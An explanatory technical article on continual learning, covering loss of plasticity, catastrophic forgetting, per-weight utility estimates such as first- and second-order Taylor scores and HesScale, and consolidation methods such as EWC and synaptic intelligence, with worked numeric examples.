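# Utility-based selective plasticity: protecting useful weights and perturbing or resetting low-utility ones in continual learning

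## Two ways a network fails when its data keep changing

Utility-based selective plasticity is an approach to *continual learning*, which means training one neural network on data whose distribution keeps changing, with no final training phase. Its methods estimate how much each part of the network contributes to performance. They make the useful parts hard to change, and they keep the other parts changeable by adding noise to them or resetting them to fresh starting values.

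Developers train most networks once, then freeze and release them. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that when substantial new data arrive, developers usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Training the old network further would be cheaper, but it tends to damage what the network has learned, and in the long run it can damage the network's ability to learn.

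Both kinds of damage occur in the network's weights. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a prediction by passing numbers through layers of units. A *unit*, also called a feature, is one hidden neuron with its incoming and outgoing connections. It multiplies each incoming number by that connection's *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The common ReLU function outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The *loss* measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and a *gradient step* moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step on successive samples. Adam, a popular variant, rescales each weight's step using running averages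 of its recent gradients.

*Weight decay* pulls each weight towards zero by multiplying it at every step by a factor slightly below one, written 1 − λ. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, treat this as a way of forgetting. A weight amounts to a sum of its past updates in which older updates count for less. Each update fades over roughly 1/λ steps, or about a thousand steps when λ is 0.001.

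### Learning from a stream

In *streaming learning*, the most restrictive form of continual learning, the learner observes one input at each step, makes a prediction, sees the correct answer, updates its weights once and discards the sample. In *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) write the correct answer at time *t* as $y_t = f_t(x_t)$. The function $f_t$ stays fixed for a while and then changes. Each fixed stretch is a task, and the learner gets no signal when the task changes. The learner's score is its online accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, where each prediction is made before the learner updates on that sample.

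Such strict rules have practical reasons, since a robot or a small device may lack the memory to store past data, and privacy may forbid storing it. But many standard methods depend heavily on stored data. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, took three standard algorithms that learn by trial and reward, normally from batches of stored experience, and cut their storage to a single interaction. Across 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, their typical performance fell close to that of random behaviour, even with the best of 30 configurations chosen separately for each task. Without a batch to average over, each sample acts on the weights at full strength, so one unusual sample can do more harm. The group addressed this by normalizing the incoming signals and the network's layers and limiting the size of each update, after which one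 of their algorithms learned Pong on a microcontroller.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier knowledge because new training overwrites the weights that held it. In his review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), French describes the classic demonstration, which McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the sums that contain a two. The network learned the new sums readily, but after a single round of training on them it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Its answers to 1+2 and 2+1 also got worse, even though both sums were in both sets. All the sums used the same weights, and the gradient computed on the twos did not include the error on the ones.

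*Loss of plasticity* is a decline, over long training on changing data, in a network's ability to learn new things. McCloskey and Cohen's network showed no sign of it, since it learned the second set without trouble. Loss of plasticity without forgetting is harder to demonstrate, because forgetting also lowers performance. Dohare and colleagues removed forgetting as a cause by keeping all the earlier classes in the training data as they trained an 18-layer image classifier on five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network was ahead at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

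Until recently, it was unclear whether this matters for language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes GPT-style models trained on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of each language per turn. After each full cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to slow straight after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh. The effect was small, and the larger models improved for a good while before it set in. The number of tokens before onset grew with model size to the power of about 0.83, so doubling a model's size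 delays the onset by a factor of roughly 1.8. Extrapolating to a billion parameters gives an onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens, though a model of that size is well beyond those tested.

Curing both failures would still leave a gap to ordinary training. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, separated the effects by comparing four ways of training on a dataset that they had split at random into four chunks:

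- training on the chunks in sequence;
- training in sequence while storing a copy of the network after every chunk, so that nothing it had learned could disappear;
- training at each stage on all the chunks so far, starting from the previous weights;
- training once, from scratch, on everything.

The difference between the first two is a measure of forgetting, and the difference between the last two is a measure of lost plasticity. The stored copies also did consistently worse than the network that saw the chunks together. Hess and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to *co-observation*: some patterns are easier to find when the data that jointly reveal them are present together. Replaying stored samples recovers some of this benefit. Streaming learning does not allow replay, so protecting and renewing weights can at best close the part of the gap that comes from forgetting and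 lost plasticity.

### What changes inside the network

The most visible sign of lost plasticity is the *dead unit*. A ReLU unit whose incoming sum is negative for every input always outputs zero, and no gradient flows back through it, so gradient steps cannot revive it while its inputs stay the same. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, preprint) tracked dead units over 800 tasks made from handwritten-digit images. In one configuration, up to a quarter of the units had died by the end.

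Older networks had a similar problem. Their sigmoid units output a value *s* between 0 and 1, and the gradient passing back through such a unit is multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*). This factor is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *s* is 0.99. A unit whose output is close to 0 or 1 therefore hardly changes, however wrong that output is. To measure how gradients shrink in modern networks, Elsayed and Mahmood counted the nonzero gradient entries. The count fell substantially under every method they tested except the three that combined weight decay with added noise.

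Weights also tend to grow. A step of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less than a small one, and very large weights can make training unstable. Finally, units become redundant. The preprint measures this with the *effective rank* of a layer, $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the $k$th singular value of the matrix of unit outputs divided by the sum of all the singular values. For a layer of 100 units, the effective rank ranges from 1, when all the units are copies of one another, to 100, when they contribute equally along independent directions. In the digit experiments, the effective rank fell as plasticity declined.

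None of these signs is reliable by itself. In the language models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three they examined closely, yet its share of near-inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. The 106-million-parameter model's average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, even though its learning had already begun to deteriorate. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that no single factor explains the onset of plasticity loss across settings. A method that removes one symptom may well help, but removing it does not prove that the network can still learn.

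### Shuffled pixels and shuffled labels

Researchers need problems that expose one failure without the other, and they create most of them in two simple ways. Both apply a random permutation to a standard image dataset and change the permutation from task to task.

*Input permutation* rearranges the pixels in the same way for every image within a task. A unit that used to respond to the curve of a 3 now receives pixels from all over the picture, so the old features are useless and the learner should overwrite them as soon as possible. A fall in online accuracy therefore points to lost plasticity. As a control, Elsayed and Mahmood trained a network with Adam and restarted it from scratch at every task. Its accuracy stayed level, which indicates that the tasks were equally hard. The network that kept training with Adam, without restarts, ended up with much lower accuracy.

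The isolation is good but probably not perfect. In the preprint's runs, accuracy rose over the first tasks before its long decline, which suggests that something carried over from one permutation to the next. The choice of which samples to score also matters. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication of a well-known method for protecting weights, used pixel-permuted digits to measure forgetting by retesting the network on earlier permutations.

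*Label permutation* keeps the images the same but shuffles the class names, so every picture of a cat might now be labeled "ship". The features that recognize cats remain useful, and only the mapping from features to labels has to change. A learner that keeps its features should therefore improve from task to task. If a learner's accuracy stays flat, it is probably destroying those features and learning them again.

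Ramesh and colleagues give good evidence that the features are reusable. They ran 2,000 label permutations on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. SGD without weight decay averaged 25.8% accuracy. With weight decay on only the final layer, at a well-chosen rate, it reached 80.1%, close to the 80.7% of their own method, which adapts the decay rate for each weight in that layer. Much of the difficulty thus lies in removing outdated label assignments from the final layer. Weight decay was applied there by design, whereas a method that scores individual weights has to identify which ones are outdated.

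A network can still lose plasticity when the labels are shuffled. With ten classes, each class has a one-in-ten chance of keeping its label, which makes the change less severe. With 47 or 100 classes the chance is far smaller, and Elsayed and Mahmood expected networks to lose plasticity as well as forget. Their four problems, each with a million samples, are divided as follows.

| Problem | What changes | Steps per task | Main difficulty |
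|---|---|---|---|
| Input-permuted MNIST (digits) | Pixel positions | 5,000 | Loss of plasticity |
| Label-permuted CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photograph) | Labels | 2,500 | Forgetting |
| Label-permuted EMNIST (47 classes of character) | Labels | 2,500 | Both |
| Label-permuted mini-ImageNet (100 classes of photograph) | Labels | 2,500 | Both |

All four problems change abruptly, but real data rarely do. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that loss of plasticity was much milder when they smoothed the transitions between tasks, for instance by averaging the pixels of the old and new arrangements or by drawing a growing share of samples from the new task. Their explanation is that a sudden switch can leave the weights in a poor local minimum of the new loss, while a gradual one lets them follow a good minimum as it moves. Networks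 therefore probably lose plasticity more slowly in practice than in permutation tests. But they can lose it even without switches, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found when they trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

### Stability for some weights, plasticity for others

The *stability-plasticity dilemma* is the tension between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and *entrenchment*, in which early learning blocks later learning, at the other. They moved a network along this continuum by changing a constant added to the sigmoid's derivative to keep gradients from vanishing. With the constant at zero, items learned early kept an advantage over later ones, and the network forgot much less once its weights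 had become entrenched. With the constant at 0.1, the early advantage disappeared. An earlier study had found entrenchment even with such a constant, so the size of the effect may depend on the training set.

A setting that applies to the whole network can only reduce one failure by worsening the other. Selective plasticity methods ease this trade-off by treating weights differently. They score each weight or unit by its *utility*, ideally the rise in loss if it were removed. They then protect high-utility parts, perturb or reset low-utility ones, or do both.

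*Synaptic consolidation* protects weights that mattered for earlier data by making them harder to change, usually through a penalty on moving them. Continual backpropagation instead renews units, steadily reinitializing a few that contribute little alongside ordinary gradient training. It kept a network learning through a long series of ImageNet tasks. Elsayed and Mahmood's utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD) combines protection and renewal in a single update. It adds random noise to the gradient and scales both down for useful weights, so they have a stronger effect on the rest.

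## Estimating how useful each weight is

The *true utility* of a weight is the amount by which the loss on a sample would rise if that weight were zero and all the others stayed as they are. With $L(w)$ for the loss at the weight's current value,

$$U = L(0) - L(w).$$

A weight's utility is positive if the network predicts better with it than without it, and negative if the network predicts worse with it. Because every utility is a difference in the same loss, Elsayed and Mahmood can rank weights from all layers together.

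Computing the true utility is simple but slow. One forward pass on the sample gives $L(w)$. To get $L(0)$ for each weight, the learner must set that weight alone to zero, run the sample through the network again and restore the weight. A network with a million weights would need a million extra forward passes per sample. That is too slow for a streaming learner, so practical methods estimate the utility from derivatives.

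### Slope and curvature

A Taylor expansion predicts the value of a function at one point from its derivatives at another. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, and let $h$ be the second derivative, or *curvature*, which gives how fast the gradient itself changes as the weight moves. Removing the weight moves it by $-w$, so

$$L(0) \approx L(w) - g w + \tfrac{1}{2} h w^2.$$

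Subtracting $L(w)$ from both sides leaves the estimate

$$U \approx -g w + \tfrac{1}{2} h w^2.$$

The first term alone is the *first-order utility*, and the two together are the *second-order utility*.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 2$. The gradient is $w - 2$ and the curvature is 1 everywhere. At $w = 1.5$, the loss is 0.125. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss to 2, so the weight's true utility is 1.875. The table gives the estimates for this and two other values of the weight, along with some simpler scores.

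| Score | $w = 1.5$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 1.875 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second-order, $-gw + \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ | 1.875 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First-order, $-gw$ | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |
| Absolute first-order, $\lvert gw \rvert$ | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Magnitude, $\lvert w \rvert$ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Squared gradient, $g^2$ | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The second-order estimate is exact here because the loss is quadratic, unlike real losses. In the middle column, the weight has reached its best value, $w = 2$. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order utility is also zero, although removing the weight would increase the loss by 2. The first-order estimate is therefore least reliable for weights that have settled, which are often the ones a learner has most reason to keep.

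Both terms come from *pruning*, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) trace the first-order idea to Mozer in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. Mozer's 1988 method with Smolensky, *skeletonization*, placed a gate with the value 1 after each unit. The negative gradient with respect to the gate estimates how much the loss would rise if the gate were closed. A year later, LeCun, Denker and Solla's *optimal brain damage* scored each weight by its curvature times its squared value. They assumed that training had converged, so that the gradient term was close to zero. In the example, the curvature term gives the correct answer at $w = 2$ but only 1.125 at $w = 1.5$. A continual learner never converges permanently, which is a reason to keep both terms.

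### Getting the curvature cheaply

Ordinary training already computes $g$ for every weight, but not $h$. For $n$ weights, the second derivatives fill an $n \times n$ matrix called the *Hessian*, and the curvatures are the $n$ entries on its diagonal. Even the diagonal takes a lot of computation to find exactly, because the curvature at a unit depends on how every pair of units in the next layer interacts. The number of operations therefore grows with the square of that layer's width.

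Elsayed and Mahmood (2022), in *HesScale*, avoid this by ignoring the pairs, as Becker and LeCun had done in 1989. Their method, also called HesScale, works backwards through the network alongside the gradient:

1. At the output layer of a classifier, it computes the curvature with respect to each unit's incoming sum exactly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is $q - q^2$, where $q$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class.
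2. For a hidden unit $i$ with incoming sum $a_i$ and activation function $\sigma$, it estimates the curvature $c_i$ from the units $k$ in the next layer: $c_i \approx \sigma'(a_i)^2 \sum_k c_k W_{ki}^2 + \sigma''(a_i) \sum_k \delta_k W_{ki}$. Here $W_{ki}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the gradient with respect to unit $k$'s incoming sum.
3. For each weight into unit $i$, it multiplies $c_i$ by the square of the number arriving through that connection. The result is $h$.

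The method handles each connection once, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. For ReLU units, $\sigma''$ is zero, so the second sum disappears. Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* that an optimizer built on HesScale took about twice as long per update as Adam, and about 1.25 times as long without the second sum.

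They also compared the estimates with exact curvatures in a small network that classified handwritten digits. HesScale's estimates were closer than those of all the alternatives, including randomized estimators that averaged 50 draws. Much of its improvement over Becker and LeCun's version came from using exact values at the output layer, which that version doesn't do.

Ignoring the pairs is safe only if their entries in the matrix are small. Elsayed and colleagues divided the size of each layer's diagonal by the size of its full matrix, measuring size as the square root of the summed squared entries. In a network with four hidden layers, the ratio was between 0.89 and 0.94 before training, compared with 0.09 for a random matrix. After 10,000 training steps, it had fallen to 0.54 in the second layer. The diagonal then held only about 29% of the summed squares (0.54 squared), so the approximation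 probably gets worse in some layers as the network learns.

### The sign of the first-order utility

The main UPGD experiments use the first-order utility, $-gw$, to keep the comparison with other gradient-based methods fair. This utility is positive exactly when gradient descent is increasing $|w|$, provided that the step is not so large that it carries the weight past zero. A gradient step with step size $\alpha$ changes the weight by $-\alpha g$. If $-gw$ is positive, this change has the same sign as the weight and pushes it further from zero. If $-gw$ is negative, the change has the opposite sign and pulls the weight towards zero.

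This can be misleading. In the example, a weight of 1.5 is growing towards 2 and gets a positive score. A weight of 3 is shrinking towards the same value and gets −3, the lowest score in the table, even though removing it would increase the loss by 1.5.

*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare et al., 2025) instead uses $|gw|$ as one of two utilities for selective weight reinitialization, which periodically resets the weights with the lowest scores. This utility estimates the size of the change in loss and ignores its direction. The shrinking weight of 3 now scores above the growing weight of 1.5, but a weight that currently does a lot of harm can also score highly.

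In pruning, there is good reason to ignore whether removing a weight raises or lowers the loss, because the goal is to keep the network's behaviour the same and a large change in either direction is unwelcome. Molchanov and colleagues found that the squared change in loss, which ranks single weights in the same order as the absolute value, matched the measured effect of removal better than the signed change did. A continual learner, however, should renew harmful weights, and the absolute score tends to protect the most harmful ones.

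### Scores that leave out part of the information

Weight magnitude is the easiest score to compute. It is based on the idea that large weights affect the output most, but it does not measure their effect on the loss, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose someone doubles all the incoming weights of a ReLU unit, including its bias (a constant added to the incoming sum), and halves its outgoing weights. The unit's output doubles, but the next layer receives the same input as before, so the network computes the same function. However, the magnitude scores of the incoming weights double and those of the outgoing weights halve. The products $gw$ and $hw^2$ do not change, because when a weight doubles, its gradient $g$ halves and its curvature $h$ falls to a quarter.

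*Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) criticizes magnitude pruning because small weights can also be important in combination with others. Even so, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that magnitude and $|gw|$ give comparable results in pruning. Magnitude may poorly predict the immediate effect of removing a weight but still work acceptably when training continues afterwards.

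The squared gradient, by contrast, leaves out the weight's value. Consolidation methods average it to measure a weight's importance and call the result Fisher information. Many optimizers also use the squared gradient to approximate curvature, but Elsayed and Mahmood cite work by Kunstner and colleagues showing that this is accurate only under strong assumptions that seldom hold in practice.

A weight's sensitivity to small changes also differs from the effect of removing it, and either can be the relevant quantity. Consider a weight at $w = 0$ with the loss $50w^2$. Its utility is zero by any estimate, since removing it changes nothing, but adding noise of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.5. The same noise would raise the loss by only 0.005 for the earlier weight at $w = 2$, which has a utility of 2. A method that perturbs low-utility weights will therefore perturb the first weight more, even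 though noise in that weight raises the loss more. Curvature alone, at 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, would correctly rank them by their sensitivity to noise.

Continual backpropagation scores whole units. Its *contribution utility*, as summarized in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), is the size of a unit's output multiplied by the sizes of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. The paper describes Elsayed and Mahmood's weight utility as taking more computation, which is certainly so for the true utility, but the first-order estimate needs only one multiplication per weight once the gradient is available. Continual backpropagation's larger saving is in memory, because it stores one score per unit instead of one per weight.

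The contribution utility does not use the loss either, so a unit can score highly even if another unit cancels its effect. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the score to tanh units, whose outputs level off near −1 and 1. A large output often means the unit is saturated and hard to change, so the adapted score favours less saturated units. It therefore combines how much a unit contributes with how easily it can still learn.

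### How well the estimates rank weights

Elsayed and Mahmood (2023) tested the estimates in *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent*, an early version of their work, using a network small enough to compute every true utility. It had five inputs, one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and a single output, for a total of 351 weights and biases. Its task was to output the sum of two of the inputs, and it learned from 2,000 samples, one at a time. At every sample, they ranked all the parameters by true utility and by each estimate, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

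The second-order utility had the highest correlation throughout. The first-order utility did worse once learning levelled off, as expected from the example at $w = 2$. The 2023 version attributes this to gradients becoming very small, while the later paper by Elsayed and Mahmood suggests that the gradients zigzag near the solution. Weight magnitude had a small correlation that shrank further during training. The correlation for the squared gradient, added in the later paper, rose over time but stayed below that of the first-order utility.

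This is good evidence that the curvature term helps, but the test suits the second-order estimate unusually well. With squared error and ReLU units, the loss is exactly quadratic in any single weight unless zeroing that weight switches a unit on or off. With one hidden layer and one output, there are also no interaction terms for HesScale to ignore. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of how well the estimate ranks weights in a deep classifier, where neither condition holds.

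### Averaging over time

A utility computed on one sample is noisy, and a weight that matters for recognizing a 7 may contribute nothing when the image is a 2. What a learner really needs is the weight's average utility over future samples. It cannot know this, so Elsayed and Mahmood use past utilities as a substitute, in the hope that the future resembles the past. They keep a *utility trace*, an exponentially decaying average:

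$$\tilde{U}_t = \beta_u \tilde{U}_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_u) U_t.$$

The decay rate $\beta_u$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives a longer memory. Because the trace starts at zero, its first values are too low, so the algorithm divides them by $1 - \beta_u^t$. With $\beta_u = 0.9$ and a first utility of 1, the trace is 0.1 after one step, and dividing by 0.1 restores the 1. In two small regression problems, traces worked better than single-sample utilities.

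After the task changes, a trace still reflects the old task for a while. Averaging can also cancel out the first-order utility of a useful weight. Suppose a weight has settled at 2 and the targets alternate between 1 and 3, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - y)^2$ for a target $y$. The true utility alternates between 0 and 4 and averages 2, while the first-order utility alternates between −2 and 2 and averages zero.

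The absolute score $|gw|$ does not cancel in this way and averages 2, which happens to be correct. But if the targets alternate between 0 and 4, it averages 4 while the true average remains 2. The trace of $|gw|$ for a settled weight therefore largely measures how noisy the gradients are. The second-order trace gives the correct average in both cases.

### From weights to units

One way to score a whole unit is by how much the loss would rise if the unit's output were zero. Zeroing all the unit's outgoing weights has the same effect, so Elsayed and Mahmood estimate a unit's utility as the sum of the utilities of its outgoing weights, leaving out the terms for interactions between those weights.

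They also prove a *conservation of utility* theorem, by which the utilities of a unit's outgoing weights and those of its incoming weights have the same sum. It rests on three assumptions:

- the off-diagonal second derivatives are zero in all layers except the last;
- all derivatives beyond the second are zero;
- the activation function outputs zero when its input is zero.

The first-order part can be checked on a ReLU unit. Suppose the unit receives inputs of 1 and 2 through weights of 0.5 and 1, so its incoming sum and output are both 2.5. Its outgoing weights are 0.4 and −0.2, and the gradients at the units they lead to are −1 and 0.5. The first-order utility of an outgoing weight is minus the product of the gradient, the unit's output and the weight, which gives 1 and 0.25. Passing the gradient back through the unit gives $-1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.5$, so the incoming weights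 have utilities of 0.25 and 1. The incoming and outgoing utilities each sum to 1.25.

For ReLU units, this first-order equality is exact if a unit's bias counts among its incoming weights. The second-order version is weaker. For two weights into the same unit, the off-diagonal second derivative is the unit's curvature times the product of the two inputs. It is zero only if the curvature or one of the inputs is zero, so the first assumption routinely fails in real networks.

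Conservation affects methods that rank all weights together. If every unit passes on the utility it receives, then, ignoring biases, every layer has the same total first-order utility, regardless of how many weights it has. The network that Elsayed and Mahmood used for digits has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 150 units, and 10 outputs, so its first layer has 235,200 weights and its last has 1,500. When the total is positive, the average weight in the last layer therefore has about 157 times the utility of the average weight in the first. A global ranking will tend to put the last layer's weights near the top, even after a label permutation, when the last layer needs to change more than any other.

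Utility estimates also seem to be less accurate for units than for weights. When Elsayed and Mahmood repeated the ranking test in 2023 on the 100 units of a network with two hidden layers, the first-order and second-order utilities both correlated poorly with the true utilities. They concluded that scoring weights would probably work better than scoring units. Molchanov and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation above 93% for whole filters (the units of an image network) in large networks trained on ImageNet. Averaging may explain part of the difference, since Molchanov and colleagues averaged each score over 30 batches of 256 images in their ImageNet pruning runs, while the ranking test used single samples.

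### Weights that matter only together

All these scores measure the usefulness of one weight at a time, with the others held fixed. This is their main flaw, and Elsayed and Mahmood acknowledge it as a limitation of their method. If two weights serve the same function, each can get a low score because the other is still there.

In a classifier with two possible answers, confidence in the correct one can depend on a single number, the *logit* $z$, with loss $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$. If $z = w_1 + w_2$ and both weights equal 5, the logit is 10 and the loss is almost zero. Removing either weight leaves a logit of 5 and raises the loss by only about 0.007. Removing both leaves a logit of 0 and raises the loss by about 0.69, to the level of a coin toss. This increase is roughly 50 times the sum of the two separate increases.

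The problem does not show up in the Taylor estimates. At a logit of 10 the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient and curvature are tiny, and the second-order utility of each weight is about 0.0008, an eighth of its true value. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) places *optimal brain surgeon* beside optimal brain damage as a foundation of later second-order pruning. Optimal brain surgeon uses the full Hessian, which includes interactions between weights. But including the interaction hardly helps here, since the estimated increase in loss from removing both weights is still only about 0.003. The estimate is too low because derivatives describe the loss near the current weights, and removing both moves the network well beyond the region where the loss is flat.

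The damage depends on how many weights a method changes before it updates its scores. Removing $w_1$ raises the true utility of $w_2$ from 0.007 to 0.69, so a method that then recalculated its scores would protect $w_2$. For this reason, Molchanov and colleagues usually removed about 2% of the filters at a time, then continued training and recomputed the scores. In the first layer of a small network, they also compared repeatedly removing the least important filter with searching every possible combination. For small numbers of filters, the exhaustive search was not significantly better.

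A method that resets both weights in the same step has no such safeguard. Even if the method reset them one after the other, a slow utility trace would delay the warning. Small perturbations are less dangerous because if noise gradually lowers the logit, the gradient grows and pushes the weights back up, and their utilities rise too.

### Utility now and performance later

Even an exact calculation of the joint effect of removing several weights would measure only the immediate loss, but a network that continues training can compensate for the removal. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained 37,000 models to test how well the immediate loss predicts later performance. In most of their experiments, they removed half of the filters in each layer, measured the loss, then retrained the network and tested it again. For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 and for larger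 models, the loss just after removal was almost uncorrelated with performance after retraining. Feng, Tao and Wang attribute this mainly to the greater complexity of modern tasks and networks.

Continual learning methods change far fewer weights at once, so the result may not carry over fully. It also matters more for resetting weights than for protecting them. Protection is meant to preserve what a weight does now, and the immediate loss is a reasonable measure of that. The choice of which weights to reset depends on how well the network will perform after it has learned again, and the findings of Feng and colleagues suggest that even the true utility may be a poor guide to that.

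## Protecting useful weights: consolidation penalties and gates

The idea of protecting individual connections comes from neuroscience. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) gives the example of riding a bicycle and playing volleyball. The two skills use overlapping muscles, and so probably some of the same neurons, yet people who take up volleyball can still ride a bike. Experiments on mice suggest how the older skill survives. When mice learn a skill, some of their synapses enlarge and stay enlarged for months while the mice learn other things. When experimenters erased the enlarged synapses, the mice lost the skill.

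Synaptic consolidation imitates this in a neural network. The learner gives each weight $i$ an importance $\Omega_i$ and, on new data, minimizes

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \kappa \sum_i \Omega_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

The *anchor* $w_i^*$ is the weight's value after earlier training, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pulls each weight toward its anchor like a spring, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Four methods published between 2016 and 2018 share this penalty and differ mainly in how they compute $\Omega$.

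### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in the 2016 paper *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (the 2025 replication has the same title). They derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. When a network learns task A and then task B, the data from A make some values of each weight more probable than others, and this probability distribution is the starting point for learning B. EWC approximates it by a bell curve centred on $w^*$, the weight's value at the end of A. The negative logarithm of this curve is, up to a constant, the quadratic $\tfrac{1}{2}F(w - w^*)^2$, which EWC uses as the penalty for that weight.

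The number $F$ is the *Fisher information*, the average of

$$\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^2,$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $y$ for input $x$. Near a minimum of the loss, $F$ equals the average curvature. It therefore measures sensitivity to small changes, which is the relevant quantity for a penalty on movement.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits under one pixel permutation after another. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and kept the first. In a sequence of ten Atari games, ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one, whereas EWC produced agents that could play several, though not as well as ten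 separate networks.

To find the cause of that gap, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise confined to weights with zero Fisher information should not have affected the score, but it lowered it as much as noise spread over all weights in inverse proportion to $F$. They concluded that EWC's estimates of which weights are unimportant were overconfident. Methods that deliberately perturb low-scoring weights risk damaging useful ones for the same reason.

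The Fisher information also shrinks as a classifier becomes confident. In the earlier two-class example, two weights of 5 give a logit of 10, and $F$ is about 0.000045 for each. At $\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}$, EWC's penalty for removing both weights is about 0.001, but removing them actually raises the loss by 0.69. The Fisher information also depends on which labels are used to compute it. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, distinguish the true Fisher information, which averages over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, from the *empirical Fisher*, which uses the observed labels. If the observed label is always the correct one, the empirical value in this example is about 22,000 times smaller than the true one. Researchers are still studying how best to compute the Fisher information, which is the subject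 of *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025).

EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it ignores how those changes combine. Take the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2$ with both weights at 2, where each has a curvature of 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 2. EWC's penalty is 1 in both cases. Garg and colleagues avoid treating weights separately by storing gradients from earlier tasks and removing the part of each new update that would interfere with those tasks. Their method still requires a signal when a task ends, and its store of gradients grows with the number of tasks.

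### Importance along the path, and without labels

EWC measures importance at a single point, in a separate pass over the data after each task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, compute it during training instead. Each time a weight moves by $\Delta w$, the loss falls by about $-g\,\Delta w$. Synaptic intelligence (SI) adds up these amounts over a task to get the weight's total contribution $\omega$, then divides by the square of the total distance $\Delta$ between the weight's starting and final values:

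$$\Omega = \sum_{\text{tasks}} \frac{\omega}{\Delta^2 + \xi}.$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. In the earlier one-weight model with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 2)^2$, suppose training moves the weight from 0 to 2 in small steps. The loss falls by 2, so $\omega = 2$. This equals the weight's true utility because the path started at zero. Dividing by $2^2$ gives $\Omega = 0.5$. With $\kappa = 1$, the penalty is $0.5(w - 2)^2$, which equals the old loss.

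Zenke and colleagues note that in real training, noisy gradients usually inflate $\omega$, so $\kappa$ typically has to be below 1. A weight that starts close to its best value also gets too little importance. If the weight in the example had started at 2, it would not have moved, and its importance would be zero despite its curvature of 1. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) raise this objection in *Memory Aware Synapses* for pretrained networks, where many useful weights hardly change.

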